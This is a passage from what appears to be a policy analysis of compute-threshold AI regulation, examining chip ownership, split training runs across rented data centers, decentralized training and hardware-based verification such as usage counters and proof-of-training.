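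A rule about a particular use, such as automated hiring, applies to a model no matter how many sites trained it. But it may apply only once somebody uses the model that way, whereas a compute threshold is meant to give the government earlier notice. Mueller's objection is strongest against very low limits. To enforce the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, governments would have to look for hardware in university departments and small companies. Enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP requires much less intrusion, because a developer needs many thousands of chips to reach it in a reasonable time.

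### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Both the size of this share and its growth support Heim and Pilz.

The other 29% came to roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. That is enough for the reference run 48 times over. The owners include Chinese companies, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many others that Epoch AI does not list separately. A dozen companies may own most of the sites suitable for the very largest runs, but a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 1% of the world's chips.

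According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several cloud companies, so a regulator can't treat using several providers as suspicious in itself. Microsoft also gets some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its customers, so the company that owns a site may not know who is using it.

Customer identification would tell regulators little they don't already know about the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly ten times as many as the reference run. If all of them trained at 40% utilization, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. A customer check would identify Anthropic as a large customer, but it would not show whether the chips had trained one large model, trained several smaller ones or answered users' questions.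 OpenAI split its 2025 computation about equally between research and development and running models for users, according to Epoch AI.

The checks would be more informative about a company that nobody yet regards as a leading developer. Such a company would struggle to buy 120,000 H100s, which would cost $3.75 billion at the price in MIRI's draft treaty, but renting them for 25 days would cost $144 million at $2 per chip-hour. Chip sales records would list only the cloud providers as buyers, so the regulator would need the providers' customer files to find the company.

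### Large campuses and mid-sized sites

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A campus of that size has a peak of about 5.9×10²⁰ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, nearly six times the cluster limit in the 2023 US order. It could complete the reference run by itself in ten days.

If a company trained one model across four such campuses, a facility-based rule with a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would still cover each one. The regulator would learn each campus's location and capacity, but not that all four had been used to train the same model. The table compares this case with smaller sites and different owners, using 8-bit speeds without sparsity.

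| Arrangement | Does the facility-based rule cover the sites? | Who could show that they trained one model? |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, four campuses of 300,000 H100s | yes | the owner |
| One owner, four sites of 30,000 H100s | no | the owner |
| One customer renting 30,000 H100s at each of four providers' large campuses | yes, but the owners' reports need not name the customer | the customer, or the providers if they compare records |
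| One customer renting four sites of 30,000 H100s from four providers | no | the customer, or the providers if they compare records |

The last case is the hardest for a regulator, because none of the sites has to report its capacity and no provider knows about the whole run. The sites need not be secret, since each could be an ordinary commercial data center with a legitimate customer. Heim and Pilz's point that large sites are hard to keep secret therefore does not help much. Satellite images might not help either, because sites this small are easy to miss.

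Decentralized projects involve even more owners, but for now they are too slow to matter for a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, achieved about 9×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take three and a half years.

That could change fairly soon. According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and this growth could last another three to six years. At that rate, a decentralized run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP less than two years after Covenant-72B. Decentralized projects could therefore pass a fixed legal threshold well before they catch up with the leading models.

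Total compute might be easier to confirm in a fully decentralized run than in a private company's run, because the participants use cryptographic proofs to check one another's work. But the regulator would have trouble finding someone responsible for reporting it. Kryś and colleagues see no obvious party to hold accountable in a network without a coordinator, although no project was fully decentralized when they wrote.

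### Evidence from the chips themselves

Some researchers want the hardware to produce evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys 20 mechanisms and finds that the most mature ones mainly use information that companies or authorities can already collect, such as billing records, electricity readings and inspections.

Software that recognizes AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic is also available. It has reached 95% accuracy on ten types of model, but its accuracy falls when a run is spread among several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to evade it. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only that each of four sites was training something, not whether they were training the same model. A chip registry, which the survey considers feasible in the near term, would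 not show that either.

H100s already contain counters that record how many operations they perform. If a provider could read the counters on the chips it rents out, it could replace the assumed 40% utilization with a measured figure, and its bills would be much better evidence. The survey rates these counters as the weakest form of metering against a dishonest operator, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. They are more useful when the provider is honest and only the customer has a reason to understate the total.

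A purpose-built, tamper-resistant meter would be more reliable. In the reference run, each of the 120,000 chips would record about 8.5×10²⁰ operations. But the regulator would need to know which chips had worked on the same model before adding these figures up, so even perfect meters would not identify a split run by themselves.

Proof-of-training methods come closer to solving that problem. The developer regularly saves the model's parameters during training and records which data it used. An inspector later repeats a few stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the saved parameters. In a low-communication run, the sites start every round from the same updated parameters. If the parameters saved at four sites matched at the start of round after round, that would be strong evidence that the sites were training one model.

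If the four sites exchange results every 100 steps, the reference run has 1,080 rounds at each site, or 4,320 in all. Repeating one site's round would take about 16,700 chip-hours, so an inspector could check 43 rounds with 1% of the chip-hours used for the run. The developer would have to let the inspector use its data and parameters, perhaps on a computing cluster that both sides trust.

According to the survey, purpose-built metering and proof of training both still need research and development. Nobody has yet produced a proof-of-training method that is both efficient and provably secure. The survey cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, such chips would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.
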